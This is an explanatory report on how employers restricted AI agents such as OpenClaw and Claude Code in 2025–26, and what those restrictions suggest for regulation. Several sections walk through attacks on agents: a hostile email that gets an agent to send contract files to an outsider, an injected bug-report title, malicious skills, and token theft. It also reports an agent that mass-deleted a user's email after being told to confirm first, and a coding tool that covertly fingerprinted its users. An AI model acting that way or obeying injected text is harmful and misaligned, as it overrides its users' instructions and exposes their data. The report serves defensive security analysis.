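# Corporate bans on AI agents and what they signal for regulation

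## What agent software is and what counts as a ban

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions in a loop and tools carry them out, for example on files, websites or accounts. In the winter of 2025–26, a free program called OpenClaw let people who had never written code use such an agent. Companies responded by barring agents from staff computers, blocking customers' agents from accounts, or limiting the agents they ran themselves.

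Governments are working out rules for the same software, and private restrictions on autonomy, meaning how much an agent does without a person approving each step, may foreshadow or shape those rules. A company's ban can foreshadow a law without either influencing the other, because managers and legislators may be reacting to the same danger. The ban shapes a law only if the people who write rules, contracts or standards take it up. In either case, an observer first has to know what the company restricted, which is often unclear from the word "ban".

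### Sorting an inbox

Suppose someone on holiday has 2,000 unread emails. They can paste some of them into a chatbot's web page and ask which ones matter. The model returns text, and the person does the archiving and replying. The person needs only their own account with the chatbot company, and the model never accesses the mailbox.

Someone using an agent such as OpenClaw might send it a WhatsApp message asking it to archive newsletters, delete junk and draft replies to clients. A program on their laptop at home receives the message and forwards it to a language model, usually one hosted by a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The program includes the person's API key, a long password that identifies the account to charge. The model responds with an action, such as fetching the fifty newest emails. The model cannot open the mailbox, so the program fetches the emails using a token that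 the person granted when they connected their email and that the program has stored since.

The program then sends the text of the fifty emails to the model, which picks the next action, such as archiving twelve of them and deleting nine. The program carries this out with the same mailbox token and fetches another batch. If an action is a command on the laptop, such as saving an attachment, it runs with the rights of the person's user account. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying agent platforms, found that OpenClaw, as of March 2026, had no default limit on how many times this loop could repeat. It ran until the agent reached the goal or the user stepped in.

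The agent in this example never uses a credential of its own. Its deletion requests reach the mail provider with a valid token for the person's account. If the mailbox is a work mailbox, the employer gave access to an employee, who has passed it on to a program. People other than the employee may also be able to instruct the agent. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, warns that OpenClaw may accept instructions from anyone in a shared channel once it is connected to that channel on a service like Slack.

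Something like the inbox example happened in February 2026. Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, described on X how OpenClaw began mass-deleting her email although she had told it to confirm before acting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer (Krebs on Security, 2026). Her instruction was only more text for the model to process. The program still had the technical permission to delete, and nothing outside the model checked whether she had confirmed.

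Security engineers would have started with the agent's permissions. Under the rule of least privilege, a program or person gets only the access a task requires. An agent that only summarises an inbox needs read-only access, which lets it see emails but not change or delete them, even if it misunderstands an instruction. OpenClaw's developers acknowledge in their online documentation that no setup is "perfectly secure" and similarly advise users to begin with the smallest access that works.

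The loop also exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which the agent mistakes text placed in an email, page or file for an instruction. One of the fifty emails might contain a line asking the agent to send the latest invoices to an outside address. The model receives that line in the same stream of text as the user's request, and if it treats the line as a command, the program has the access to carry it out.

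Writers disagree about what counts as an agent. In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) settled on a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A few weeks later Willison (2025) complained that OpenAI was still using a vaguer definition, a system that "can do work independently on behalf of the user", which would include a good deal of ordinary automation. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, need a test that works on an office computer, so they count software as an agent if it reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings. A commercial coding assistant and a home-made script of a few dozen lines both pass this test, so an employer that bans one product by name has not banned agents in general.

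Li and colleagues also require that the software can act without a person approving each step. Under their definition, software stops being an agent once a company requires an employee to approve every action. The wider definition is more useful for studying restrictions, because many restrictions leave the software in place and only reduce its autonomy.

### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer who had founded a PDF software company, released the program on 24 November 2025 as a weekend project. It was first called Clawdbot, a pun on Claude, the Anthropic model it then ran on. Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and according to Li and colleagues, the program became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw two days later.

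By then OpenClaw's popularity was already surging. GitHub, the site where developers publish code, lets users mark a project with a star. When Steinberger announced the final name on OpenClaw's blog, he counted more than 100,000 stars and 2 million visitors in a single week. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) reports that the star count passed 114,000 on 30 January. Li and colleagues date the take-off to 29 January, which is hard to reconcile with those figures, since much of the rise must have come before the last renaming. They put the count at over 360,000 by late April, after the project had become the most-starred software on GitHub. But starring a project takes only one click, and many people who did so may never have run the program, let alone at work. Public interest had fallen well below its March peak by the time *OpenClaw 2.0 is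 here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026) was published.

On 14 February Steinberger wrote on steipete.me that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and stay independent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the next day that the company would keep supporting the project (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). The foundation launched in mid-2026 as an American non-profit. According to its launch announcement on OpenClaw's blog, OpenAI is a major donor, and Steinberger still makes the technical decisions while leading a team inside OpenAI. OpenClaw therefore has close ties to one of the largest AI companies, even though IT departments came to see it as a prime example of risk.

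Steinberger's slogan for the design was "Your assistant. Your machine. Your rules." A central process, the Gateway, runs continuously on a laptop, a home server or a rented server. It maintains the connections to chat apps and stores credentials, which the March 2026 version kept in plain text in a folder in the user's home directory. Users extend the program with "skills", which are packages of instructions and code, many of them from a public marketplace called ClawHub. The program keeps its memory between sessions in text files.

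By default, an agent inherits the privileges of the account that installs it, as IMDA explained, and can open any file that the user can open. *The trust boundary*, a page of OpenClaw's official documentation, describes the default configuration as a personal assistant for "one trusted operator". Sandboxing, which would confine the agent's commands to a sealed-off environment, is off by default, and the agent runs commands without asking first. A company can change both settings. The defaults make some sense for a hobbyist with a spare computer, but on a work laptop the operator is an employee, and the machine and much of the data belong to somebody else.

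The project has since tried to win over employers. Version 2.0, released at the end of August 2026, added role-based permissions and approval controls and strengthened sandboxing. An edition for organisations followed a month later. Lin (2026) described it in *OpenClaw Enterprise* as ready for internal pilots but not yet at version 1.0.

### Three kinds of restriction

A staff ban is an employer's rule against using an agent on work devices, networks or accounts. Such bans predate agents. In 2023 Samsung barred its staff from generative AI tools after finding that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Canale and Soulis count this episode as part of the longer history of shadow IT, which is hardware, software or services that employees use without the IT department's approval. These employees are rarely malicious; they mostly want to work faster than the official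 tools allow. Canale and Soulis argue that an unapproved agent differs from earlier shadow IT because it can itself install packages, schedule scripts and call outside services, all with the employee's rights.

An access ban is a service's refusal to let its customers' agents log in or act for them. A bank that blocks a budgeting agent is imposing an access ban, even if the customer willingly gave the agent their password. The agent can be a separate program, like OpenClaw, or part of an AI browser, which is a web browser with a built-in model that can read pages and act on them. A shop that blocks an AI browser from checking out for a customer is also imposing an access ban.

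An in-house limit is a restriction a company places on agents it runs itself. For example, a retailer might let its customer-service agent draft refunds but require an employee to release the money. IMDA recommends requiring human approval before an agent makes a financial transaction, runs code in a live system, deletes critical data or sends an external message on the organisation's behalf. Some companies give their agents far more freedom. Lin reports that OpenAI runs OpenClaw agents with full access to its codebases, and quotes an engineer there whose team's agent can trace a bug, fix it and merge the fix into the shared code.

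One company can have more than one of these restrictions at once. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) advises keeping the program off standard workstations and, if a test is necessary, running it on an isolated machine with its own credentials and no sensitive data. An employer that tests OpenClaw this way has a staff ban on its laptops and an in-house limit on its test machine. A reporter could truthfully write either that the company has banned OpenClaw or that it is trying it out.

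### What reports call a ban

In the strictest sense, a ban is a formal company policy, a written rule that binds all staff and that the employer can enforce with discipline. It normally has an owner, a scope and some procedure for exceptions. A manager's informal instruction has less force and reach. A team leader who writes "nobody install this, please" in the group chat has banned the program for perhaps a dozen people, on their own judgement, and the rule may lapse when they change jobs. If an employee mentions the instruction to a journalist, the journalist can still report it as the company's ban.

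A technical block is a control that stops the agent from running, connecting or logging in. It can exist without any rule about agents. Many IT departments use an allowlist, a list of approved programs with everything else blocked by default. An allowlist written in 2020 would have stopped OpenClaw on the day of its release, even if nobody had considered agents when writing it. A company can also have a rule about agents without a technical block. The detection program that Canale and Soulis built for Windows computers shows the employee a notice that they must acknowledge, but leaves the agent running.

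The broadest claim about how common bans are comes from Lin, who wrote in September 2026 that "the default stance of IT in most organizations" was to ban platforms like OpenClaw altogether. Lin based this on feedback from organisations, not a count, and was announcing a product meant to solve the problem. The "default stance" may also just reflect allowlists, which block any software that hasn't been approved. The statement is therefore poor evidence that most organisations had considered agents and decided against them, though it is decent evidence that OpenClaw's developers kept meeting refusals.

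Advice against using agent software is not binding, even when a security vendor words it strongly. Microsoft wrote in February 2026 that the appropriate decision for most environments might be not to deploy OpenClaw. Advice can turn into bans, however. The Slovenian computing magazine Monitor reported in *OpenClaw z novo poslovno različico rešuje ugled izvirnega izdelka* (2026) that corporate IT departments began forbidding OpenClaw en masse after analysts called it an unacceptable cyber risk. Advice also goes out of date quickly. Within months of its warning, Microsoft announced Scout, a line of always-on workplace agents that, according to OpenClaw's foundation, runs on OpenClaw technology.

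Public bodies also give advice, which headlines can easily misreport as regulation. In a May 2026 document, IMDA advises companies to keep the open-source version of OpenClaw away from mission-critical systems and off primary work devices that hold sensitive data. The document is a case study of good practice under Singapore's framework for agents, and it forbids nothing. Its recommendations draw partly on the experience of companies that had tried the software, including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. In this case, private caution did feed into a government text, but as practical precautions for people who intend to use the agent.

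## Employers that barred agents from work computers

On 1 December 2025, when OpenClaw was a week old and almost unknown, the advisory firm Gartner published *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*. Its analysts Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts wrote that heads of corporate security "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*. The report was only advice to Gartner's clients, but it gave security departments a recommendation from a well-known firm that they could show their managers.

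Gartner's definition covers any browser that has an AI sidebar and can complete tasks by itself, including on sites that require a login. This clearly included new products such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. The technology site Thurrott noted in *Gartner* that Microsoft Edge, which comes free with Windows, also met the definition, and that Google was adding similar abilities to Chrome. An employer that followed the advice strictly would have had to block Edge, or at least turn off its AI features.

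Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* describes several dangers on Gartner's list. An attacker might use prompt injection or lure the browser to a phishing site that collects passwords. Even without an attacker, the browser might send confidential data to the AI company's servers during normal use or book the wrong flights at the employer's expense. Employees might also have it complete their compulsory cybersecurity training.

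Gartner used the words "for now" in the title, but it expected that understanding the risks would take "years, not months". Companies with little tolerance for risk might need to keep their blocks for longer. A company could approve a browser if it assessed the AI service behind it and found the security acceptable. It would then have to teach staff that the browser might send anything on their screens to that service.

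Several people in the industry doubted that companies could complete such an assessment. Will Tran of Spin.AI, a security vendor, told TechNewsWorld that AI companies would not let customers audit the inner workings of their models. Akhil Verghese of Krazimo, an AI consultancy, added that the terms of service might change after the assessment. If they are right, a careful company could never finish the assessment, so it would have no clear point at which to lift its temporary block. Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, which sells security training, told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans rarely last. He recommended assessing individual AI services instead, which Tran considered difficult.

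Thurrott wrote that no AI browser of the time was good at automating tasks, so a company that blocked them gave up little. None of these three outlets named an employer that had acted on the advice. On 16 December, a University of Hong Kong page, *Gartner* (2025), repeated the warning, also as advice rather than a ban.

### The first OpenClaw cases

Employers began to act against OpenClaw eight weeks after Gartner's report. WIRED magazine described several early cases in February 2026. Massive, an internet proxy company, warned its staff against the program on 26 January, before any employee had installed it. Valere, a software developer, banned the program on 29 January. Both companies later ran trials of it.

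WIRED's most famous case has the weakest support. *Meta and Other Tech Firms Restrict OpenClaw Use Amid Mounting Security Fears* (Hills, 2026) reports that a Meta executive told the magazine anonymously that he had recently instructed his team to keep OpenClaw off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs. He feared that the program would cause a privacy breach in an otherwise secure setting.

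The executive threatened dismissal, but he was speaking only of his own team and is the only source, so his warning doesn't establish a company-wide policy. Other managers at Meta may have given the same order, or none. His instruction was about regular work laptops, and it is unclear what the team could do on a spare machine. Summer Yue, the Meta director whose inbox OpenClaw began deleting, was using the program that same month. Because an employer's rule may not cover a private mailbox on a private computer, her case doesn't show whether Meta had a company-wide ban.

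WIRED's editors first put the word "ban" in the headline and later replaced it with wording about restrictions, but the claim of a ban still appears in the OECD's online monitor of AI incidents, where software writes the summaries. *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), an entry in the monitor, lists Meta among major technology companies that banned the program. It cites privacy breaches and unpredictable behaviour in almost the same words that Hills uses, so the claim about Meta probably comes from the same interview. Anyone who counts bans from entries like this one would record a company-wide ban at Meta, when the evidence is one manager's account of an order to his team.

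### Kakao, Naver and Karrot

Better evidence comes from South Korea, where three of the best-known internet companies had told employees by 8 February not to use OpenClaw at work (Seo, 2026, *AI Freely Controls Computers*). They were Kakao, which runs the dominant messaging app; Naver, which runs the largest search engine; and Karrot (Danggeun in Korean), a second-hand marketplace. A Kakao representative confirmed that the company had restricted the program on its internal network and work devices to protect "the company's information assets".

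Seo cites only the IT industry in general for Naver and Karrot, as does Asiae's *AI Agent "Opeunkeullo" That Operates Your PC For You* ("Opeunkeullo" is OpenClaw spelled as it sounds in Korean). The two articles are so similar that they may share a source, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Still, companies this prominent could easily have denied a false report.

Bizhankook's *'AI-Focused' Naver and Kakao* adds that Karrot also blocked access to Moltbook, a social network for OpenClaw agents. It attributes the restrictions to a judgement that existing security systems could not control agents with access to internal systems and data. That concern applies to agents in general, although the notices named a single product. All three companies promote AI in their own businesses. According to both Seo and Bizhankook, they had not publicly restricted a specific AI tool since the bans on the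 Chinese model DeepSeek in early 2025.

The restrictions were precautions. None of the Korean articles describes a leak at Kakao, Naver or Karrot. The OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* classes the episode as a hazard, its category for harm that could plausibly happen but has not. The entry's summary is less precise and says that the program "led to incidents of data exposure". Asiae mentions reports of exposed API keys and of prompt injection attacks that extracted personal and financial information, but it does not connect them with the three companies.

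Kakao's statement covers the company's network and devices, so employees could still run OpenClaw at home. Many Koreans seem to have wanted to do so. Asiae reported that the Mac mini, a small Apple desktop popular for running the program, had sold out at the country's large online retailers and would take more than a month to arrive from Apple's own site. The statement doesn't mention work accounts, so an employee who connected a Kakao mailbox to an agent on a home computer would arguably have complied with its wording, though other rules about confidential data would probably have forbidden this.

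Kim Sunghoon, who heads the Korean AI company Upstage, wanted people to be careful but also to test and build as much as they could. He wrote on social media that a week with OpenClaw and related services had left him with "surprise, fear, and excitement".

### Alibaba and Claude Code

Alibaba's July 2026 ban on Claude Code had more to do with the supplier, Anthropic. Claude Code is a coding agent that can edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. On 2 July Alibaba told staff that the program carried "back-door risks" and had been added to a list of high-risk software. The ban on using it in the office took effect on 10 July. *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen and Jiang, 2026), a South China Morning Post article, quotes the internal notice, which the newspaper had seen.

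A few days earlier, developers had found that Claude Code inspected the computer it ran on, including its time zone and proxy settings, and put subtle markers into the prompts it sent to Anthropic. The markers could help identify users with links to China. An Anthropic employee said on X that this was an experiment from March, meant to catch unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. These details come from a Reuters report that the Singaporean news site AsiaOne carried as *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026).

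Any employer might remove a program that secretly reports on its users, but Alibaba was also in a dispute with Anthropic. In June Anthropic had accused Alibaba of the largest distillation attack it had ever detected. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited Chinese companies from using its models, as PYMNTS notes in *Alibaba Blocks Staff From Using Anthropic AI Amid Security Concerns* (2026). Alibaba's staff were therefore not supposed to have the tool in the first place, which made hidden code that detects Chinese users an especially serious problem for the company. Alibaba also had its own coding platform, Qoder, to promote, and it told employees to switch to it. There is little sign that the company wanted AI to do less of its engineers' work.

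This ban's existence is better documented than that of any other in the record. Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, so the newspaper's account of the company's motives calls for some caution, but Reuters had its own source for the ban, and so did the American broadcaster CNBC. The accounts differ on scope. The notice in Shen and Jiang names only Claude Code, while CNBC's sources, according to PYMNTS, said that employees had to uninstall Anthropic's models and agent products in general.

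### Meta and Microsoft use less Claude

In October 2026 Meta and Microsoft were also steering their staff away from Claude, but neither had banned it. The Information broke the story in *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic's Claude*. *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Microsoft had expected to spend about $1 billion on Anthropic's technology for internal use in 2026, but then cut that budget by a third. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company was directing staff to GitHub Copilot, its own coding tool, but that engineers could still choose other models.

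The number of Meta employees using Claude Code fell from roughly 60,000 earlier in the year to about 30,000. The company promoted its own tools, Muse Code and MetaCode. The Chinese portal 凤凰网, in *消息称Meta和微软要求员工减少使用Claude，多用自家AI节省成本* (2026), gives cost as the motive and adds that Meta had laid off around 10% of its workforce in the spring. If the layoffs affected Claude Code users in proportion, they would account for about 6,000 of the 30,000 lost users, and most of the fall would have come from employees who stayed and changed tools.

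The remaining users used Claude Code heavily. Meta spent more than $105 million on it in 28 days, according to 凤凰网, or around $3,500 for each of the 30,000 users. At that price, a company could want to cut back even if it had no security concerns. AI costs are also hard to budget for. Kanchwala cites a Wall Street Journal report that only 11% of nearly 400 businesses surveyed could accurately forecast their AI spending.

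Microsoft had imposed a narrower restriction in June, limiting its employees' use of one model, Claude Fable 5, over Anthropic's retention of customers' data (iTnews' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*). A limit on a model also affects any agent that runs on it, even if the employer doesn't object to the agent itself.

### The reasons compared

The cases below are in date order. For Naver, Karrot and Meta, the date is when the press reported the restriction, though the companies may have acted earlier.

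| Date | Organisation | What it restricted | Reason given | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | Gartner, advising clients | All AI browsers | Data loss, prompt injection, mistaken actions | Strong for the advice, from a report by named analysts; no evidence that any employer followed it |
| 26 January 2026 | Massive | OpenClaw, then named Clawdbot | Unvetted software | Fair: WIRED's reporting |
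| 29 January 2026 | Valere | OpenClaw | Security | Fair: WIRED's reporting |
| By 8 February 2026 | Kakao | OpenClaw on the internal network and work devices | Protection of company information | Strong: on-record statement in Seo |
| By 8 February 2026 | Naver | OpenClaw inside the company | Security systems could not control agents | Fair: several press reports, no named source |
| By 8 February 2026 | Karrot | OpenClaw and Moltbook | Security systems could not control agents | Fair: several press reports, no named source; only Bizhankook mentions Moltbook |
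| Mid-February 2026 | One team at Meta | OpenClaw on regular work laptops | Privacy breach, unpredictable behaviour | Weak: one anonymous executive |
| June 2026 | Microsoft | Claude Fable 5, in part | Data retention | Fair: report in iTnews |
| 2 July 2026, in force 10 July | Alibaba | Claude Code, perhaps all Anthropic products | Back-door risk | Strong: internal notice, plus sources at Reuters and CNBC |
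| October 2026 | Microsoft | Nothing barred; smaller budget for Claude | Cost | Good: The Information, with a company spokesperson on the staff guidance |
| October 2026 | Meta | Nothing barred; staff steered to in-house tools | Cost | Fair: The Information, using internal figures |

Each reason for a restriction implies a different condition for lifting it. Massive objected that nobody had vetted the program. A company can resolve that objection by testing the program, and may then decide to allow it. The same objection would apply to any new program with broad access to a computer, whether or not it contained a language model.

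Data leakage is the most common concern among the employers in the table. Samsung had the same concern about chatbots in 2023, but an employee had to paste the source code into the chatbot, while an agent with access to the files can send them out without anyone deciding to share them. An employer with this concern might accept an agent that cannot reach confidential files or that runs entirely on the company's own servers. Microsoft's limit on Fable 5 suggests that the supplier could also address the concern by changing how it stores customers' data.

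Unpredictability is the concern most directly connected with autonomy. An agent might run on an approved computer, send no data to outsiders and still delete the wrong folder. Testing can show how often this happens, but Gartner's analysts wrote that "erroneous actions by AI agents will remain a concern", as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. A ban would address this worry, as would requiring a person to approve important actions. The clearest example of an employer acting on it is the Meta executive, whose order covered one team. The Korean companies also had doubts about controlling agents, but they were mainly concerned about what the software could access.

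Alibaba objected to Claude Code because Anthropic made it and had hidden tracking code in it. The same objections would have applied to an Anthropic chatbot that could not act, just as the DeepSeek bans of 2025 applied to a model that mostly answered questions. Removing the tracking code might have satisfied Alibaba where making Claude Code less autonomous would not, though the dispute over distillation would have remained.

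Cost is the only reason in the table unrelated to harm. It is somewhat related to autonomy, because an agent that works for hours calls the model many more times than a chatbot that answers one question. A company might therefore shorten its agents' runs to save money, which could look like a safety measure to outsiders. In October, though, Meta and Microsoft were mainly moving staff from a competitor's tools to their own.

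### How common staff bans are

All eight employers in the table are technology companies, which probably reflects how such cases become public. People at technology companies try new programs early, and reporters cover these companies closely. A hospital or law firm with an allowlist has no need to send out a notice about OpenClaw, and if it did, a journalist would be less likely to hear about it. The table therefore cannot show whether bans are more common in technology than in medicine or law.

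Large surveys from 2026 give some idea of how many companies use agents. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, more than half of whom said their AI could act on its own. IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 senior executives in 20 industries between April and June. According to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026), 48% said AI agents acted across workflows in their companies, and 75% said governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action. Such a delay might equally be a ban on one product or a slow contract review.

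These figures don't give the share of employers that ban agents. IBM surveyed executives responsible for AI strategy, governance or implementation, and a company that refuses to use agents is less likely to employ such an executive. The sample therefore probably leaves out some of the strictest employers. A company can also forbid OpenClaw on staff laptops while its IT department runs an approved agent from another supplier. That company would count among the 48% and also fit Lin's claim that most IT departments ban platforms like OpenClaw by default.

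## The security reasons companies give

Employers that restricted OpenClaw mostly said they were protecting company information or could not control the software. Some of the dangers behind these explanations came from mistakes in OpenClaw's code, which its developers could correct in an update, while others affect any program that reads text from strangers and can act on it. An employer worried about a coding mistake can lift its ban once the update is out, but one worried about agents in general would have to restrict OpenClaw's competitors too.

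### Access under the user's identity

An office worker's account usually gives access to far more than the worker ever looks at, including shared folders, old customer records and years of chat. Employers tolerate this partly because one person reads slowly and has a job to lose. An agent running under the same account can open the same material much faster.

In SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, Jeremy Turner, who runs threat research at the security-rating company, compares installing OpenClaw to hiring somebody and giving them whatever data is on the machine. But a new employee gets their own account, which the company can limit or close. An agent on a laptop normally uses its user's account, so the company's other systems record the agent's actions as the user's.

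Anyone who takes over the agent also gets this access. OX Security's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach* also describes OpenClaw's folder of unencrypted credentials. The folder makes a takeover worse because an intruder who copied it could use many of the accounts without going through the agent again.

### An email that asks for files

Suppose an employee connects an agent to their work mailbox and the company's file store, and asks it to summarize new mail every morning. An outsider sends an email that looks like a routine question from a supplier, but further down it contains a request to send a folder of contracts to an outside address.

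The model receives the email and the employee's request in the same stream of text, and nothing in the design reliably marks the email as material to summarise and the request as an order to follow. If the model treats the supplier's sentence as part of its task, it outputs a command to share the folder, and the program carries it out because the employee has given it access to the file store.

The outsider doesn't need to log in, because the employee has already done so and the program holds a valid token. A password doesn't stop this, and neither does a code sent to the employee's phone.

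A firewall blocks connections that the company doesn't permit, but both halves of the attack use permitted ones: incoming email and employees' file sharing through the approved service. Jamieson O'Reilly, a penetration tester quoted by Krebs on Security, similarly said that data leaving through a hijacked agent's existing connections looks like normal traffic.

Staff training teaches people to be suspicious of odd messages, but an agent opens the message before any person does. The employee may first learn of it from the agent's summary, if the summary includes it. The employee could add a standing instruction to ignore requests found in emails. That may help, but the same model processes both the instruction and the outsider's text, and it could still follow the outsider's.

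Limits on access work better because they do not depend on how the model reads the message. An agent with no connection to the file store cannot share the contracts, but the mailbox still holds private information. Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", which Krebs on Security also describes, is a useful guide to what else to remove. It lists three conditions that together allow an agent to leak private data: access to that data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world.

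An email summariser has to read private messages, many of them from strangers, so the employer has to remove the third element, the agent's ability to send information out. It can give the agent read-only access to the mailbox, block it from sending messages or opening web addresses, and show the summary only to the employee. An outsider could still distort the summary, perhaps by making a false invoice look genuine. But a person would still have to pay it, and staff training covers that kind of fraud.

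Such an agent can no longer answer the supplier, though many users would want it to. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that more access makes these systems "more fun and interesting" but also more dangerous (Goldman, 2026, *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*).

Attackers have used injected text outside the laboratory. Krebs on Security recounts an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant whose developers had set up a model to sort incoming bug reports. On 28 January 2026 an attacker filed a report with an instruction hidden in its title, then exploited several other vulnerabilities to get a malicious package into an official Cline update. The update put OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. Ordinary security measures might have stopped the steps that followed the injection. An employer could therefore find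 OpenClaw on the laptop of someone who had obeyed the ban.

### Harmful add-ons

OpenClaw's skills run with all of the agent's permissions. According to Snyk (2026), a software security company, a newly installed skill can use the command line, the user's files and the messaging accounts. In early February, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill on ClawHub without a security review.

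A skill comes with a list of the permissions it needs, but its author writes that list. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, examined OpenClaw's code as of 5 March and found nothing that checked a skill's behaviour against its list. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, concludes that installing a malicious skill hands over complete control of the agent's identity. Scanning for malicious code catches only part of the problem, because a skill can also contain harmful instructions in plain English.

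Several companies counted the malicious skills and got very different results. The security company Koi (2026) audited every skill on ClawHub and first found 341 malicious ones among 2,857, or about 12%. It attributed 335 of them to what appeared to be a single campaign. By 16 February its count had risen to 824, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the share had fallen to about 8%. *ASTELD*, by Li and colleagues, gives a later total of 1,184.

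Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second marketplace on 5 February and confirmed 76 as malicious, or about 2%. Snyk's staff had reviewed only hundreds of the skills by hand, so 76 is best read as a minimum. According to Unit 42, the security firm Bitdefender judged about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first few weeks to be malicious. The two companies examined different collections on different days and required different amounts of evidence to call a skill malicious.

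Snyk added to the confusion with a headline announcing "1467 malicious payloads" and prompt injection in 36% of skills. In the article, 1,467 is the number of skills with any security flaw, including careless ones such as a password left in the text. Snyk's table lists prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub skills. An employer who read only the headline would have greatly overestimated how many skill authors meant harm, though even 2% is a lot for software that can access everything the agent can.

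### CVE-2026-25253

Users manage OpenClaw through a control panel, a web page that connects to the Gateway, the program's central process. In January the security company depthfirst found that an outsider could take over the agent through this panel. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-25253 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) rates its severity at 8.8 out of 10.

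A web link could set which Gateway the panel connected to. The panel connected automatically, without checking the address, and sent the secret token that protects the user's Gateway. If the user clicked an attacker's link, the attacker received the token and could then switch off OpenClaw's safety settings and run commands on the user's computer.

Some users had set the Gateway to accept connections only from their own computer, but this did not protect them. Their browser made the outgoing connection, so a firewall that blocked incoming traffic would not have stopped it either.

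OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, released on 29 January. The details became public in depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), dated 1 February. Users who updated promptly were therefore safe from this attack before most people had heard of it. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* reported that nobody had confirmed widespread attacks using the flaw.

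### Control panels on the open internet

Some users made the control panel reachable from anywhere, often so they could use an agent on a rented server. O'Reilly found hundreds of badly configured panels that let any visitor read the agent's stored credentials and months of private messages. A visitor could also change what the owner saw, for instance by filtering out certain messages.

Companies that scan the internet soon published much larger numbers. The main early counts are in Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* and Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, written for the security-rating company Bitsight. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) dates SecurityScorecard's report to 9 February. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*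 (2026) adds a later count from Censys data.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Installations | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Search for two titles of the control panel's web page |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | More than 30,000 | All installations observed during the period |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard | 24,034, then 40,214 | Search by page title, then by the page's icon |
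| Later in February | SecurityScorecard, cited by CyberDesserts | 135,000 | Continuous scanning |
| Late March | Li and colleagues | About 500,000 | Public reports of live checks |
| 31 March | Censys data in CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Search for the software on four network ports |

Some of the growth was real. Censys watched the number of panels rise from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in less than a week. But the count also depends on the search terms. In January, Censys searched for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", so it would have missed any panel that already carried the name OpenClaw. In SecurityScorecard's scan, 22% of the panels with a visible title carried that name.

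Counts also depend on whether they measure installations or internet addresses, because one address can host several installations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard found 40,214 installations at 28,663 addresses. SecurityScorecard's own summary gives 42,900 addresses. The summary drew on a dashboard that refreshed every 15 minutes, so the two address counts probably come from different times.

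The late-March figures are the hardest to reconcile. Li and colleagues give a figure about eight times the one in CyberDesserts for the same month. The lower figure deserves more trust because CyberDesserts publishes the exact search it used, which anyone with access to Censys can repeat. CyberDesserts also infers a 53% fall since February, but it compares one company's scan with another's, so some of the fall may come from the change of method.

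Censys found that most reachable panels still required a token before showing anything useful. SecurityScorecard flagged 15,200 installations, or 35% of its total, as vulnerable to a complete takeover of the machine. Its researchers blamed OpenClaw for accepting connections from the whole internet by default, but Censys and Li et al. both describe the default as local access only. If they are right, users caused most of the exposure by changing the setting or copying a careless guide.

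None of these totals is very useful to an employer deciding about staff laptops. About half of the installations in the 31 March count ran on the cloud services of three Chinese companies, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Such a scan would normally miss a laptop behind an office firewall. A scan of the company's own addresses would also miss an employee's private cloud server, even if the agent on it held work passwords.

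### Weak logs

After a suspected leak, a company needs to know which files the agent opened and where it sent them. Ge found that OpenClaw kept its logs in an ordinary folder that the agent itself could change. An attacker in control of the agent could therefore delete the evidence.

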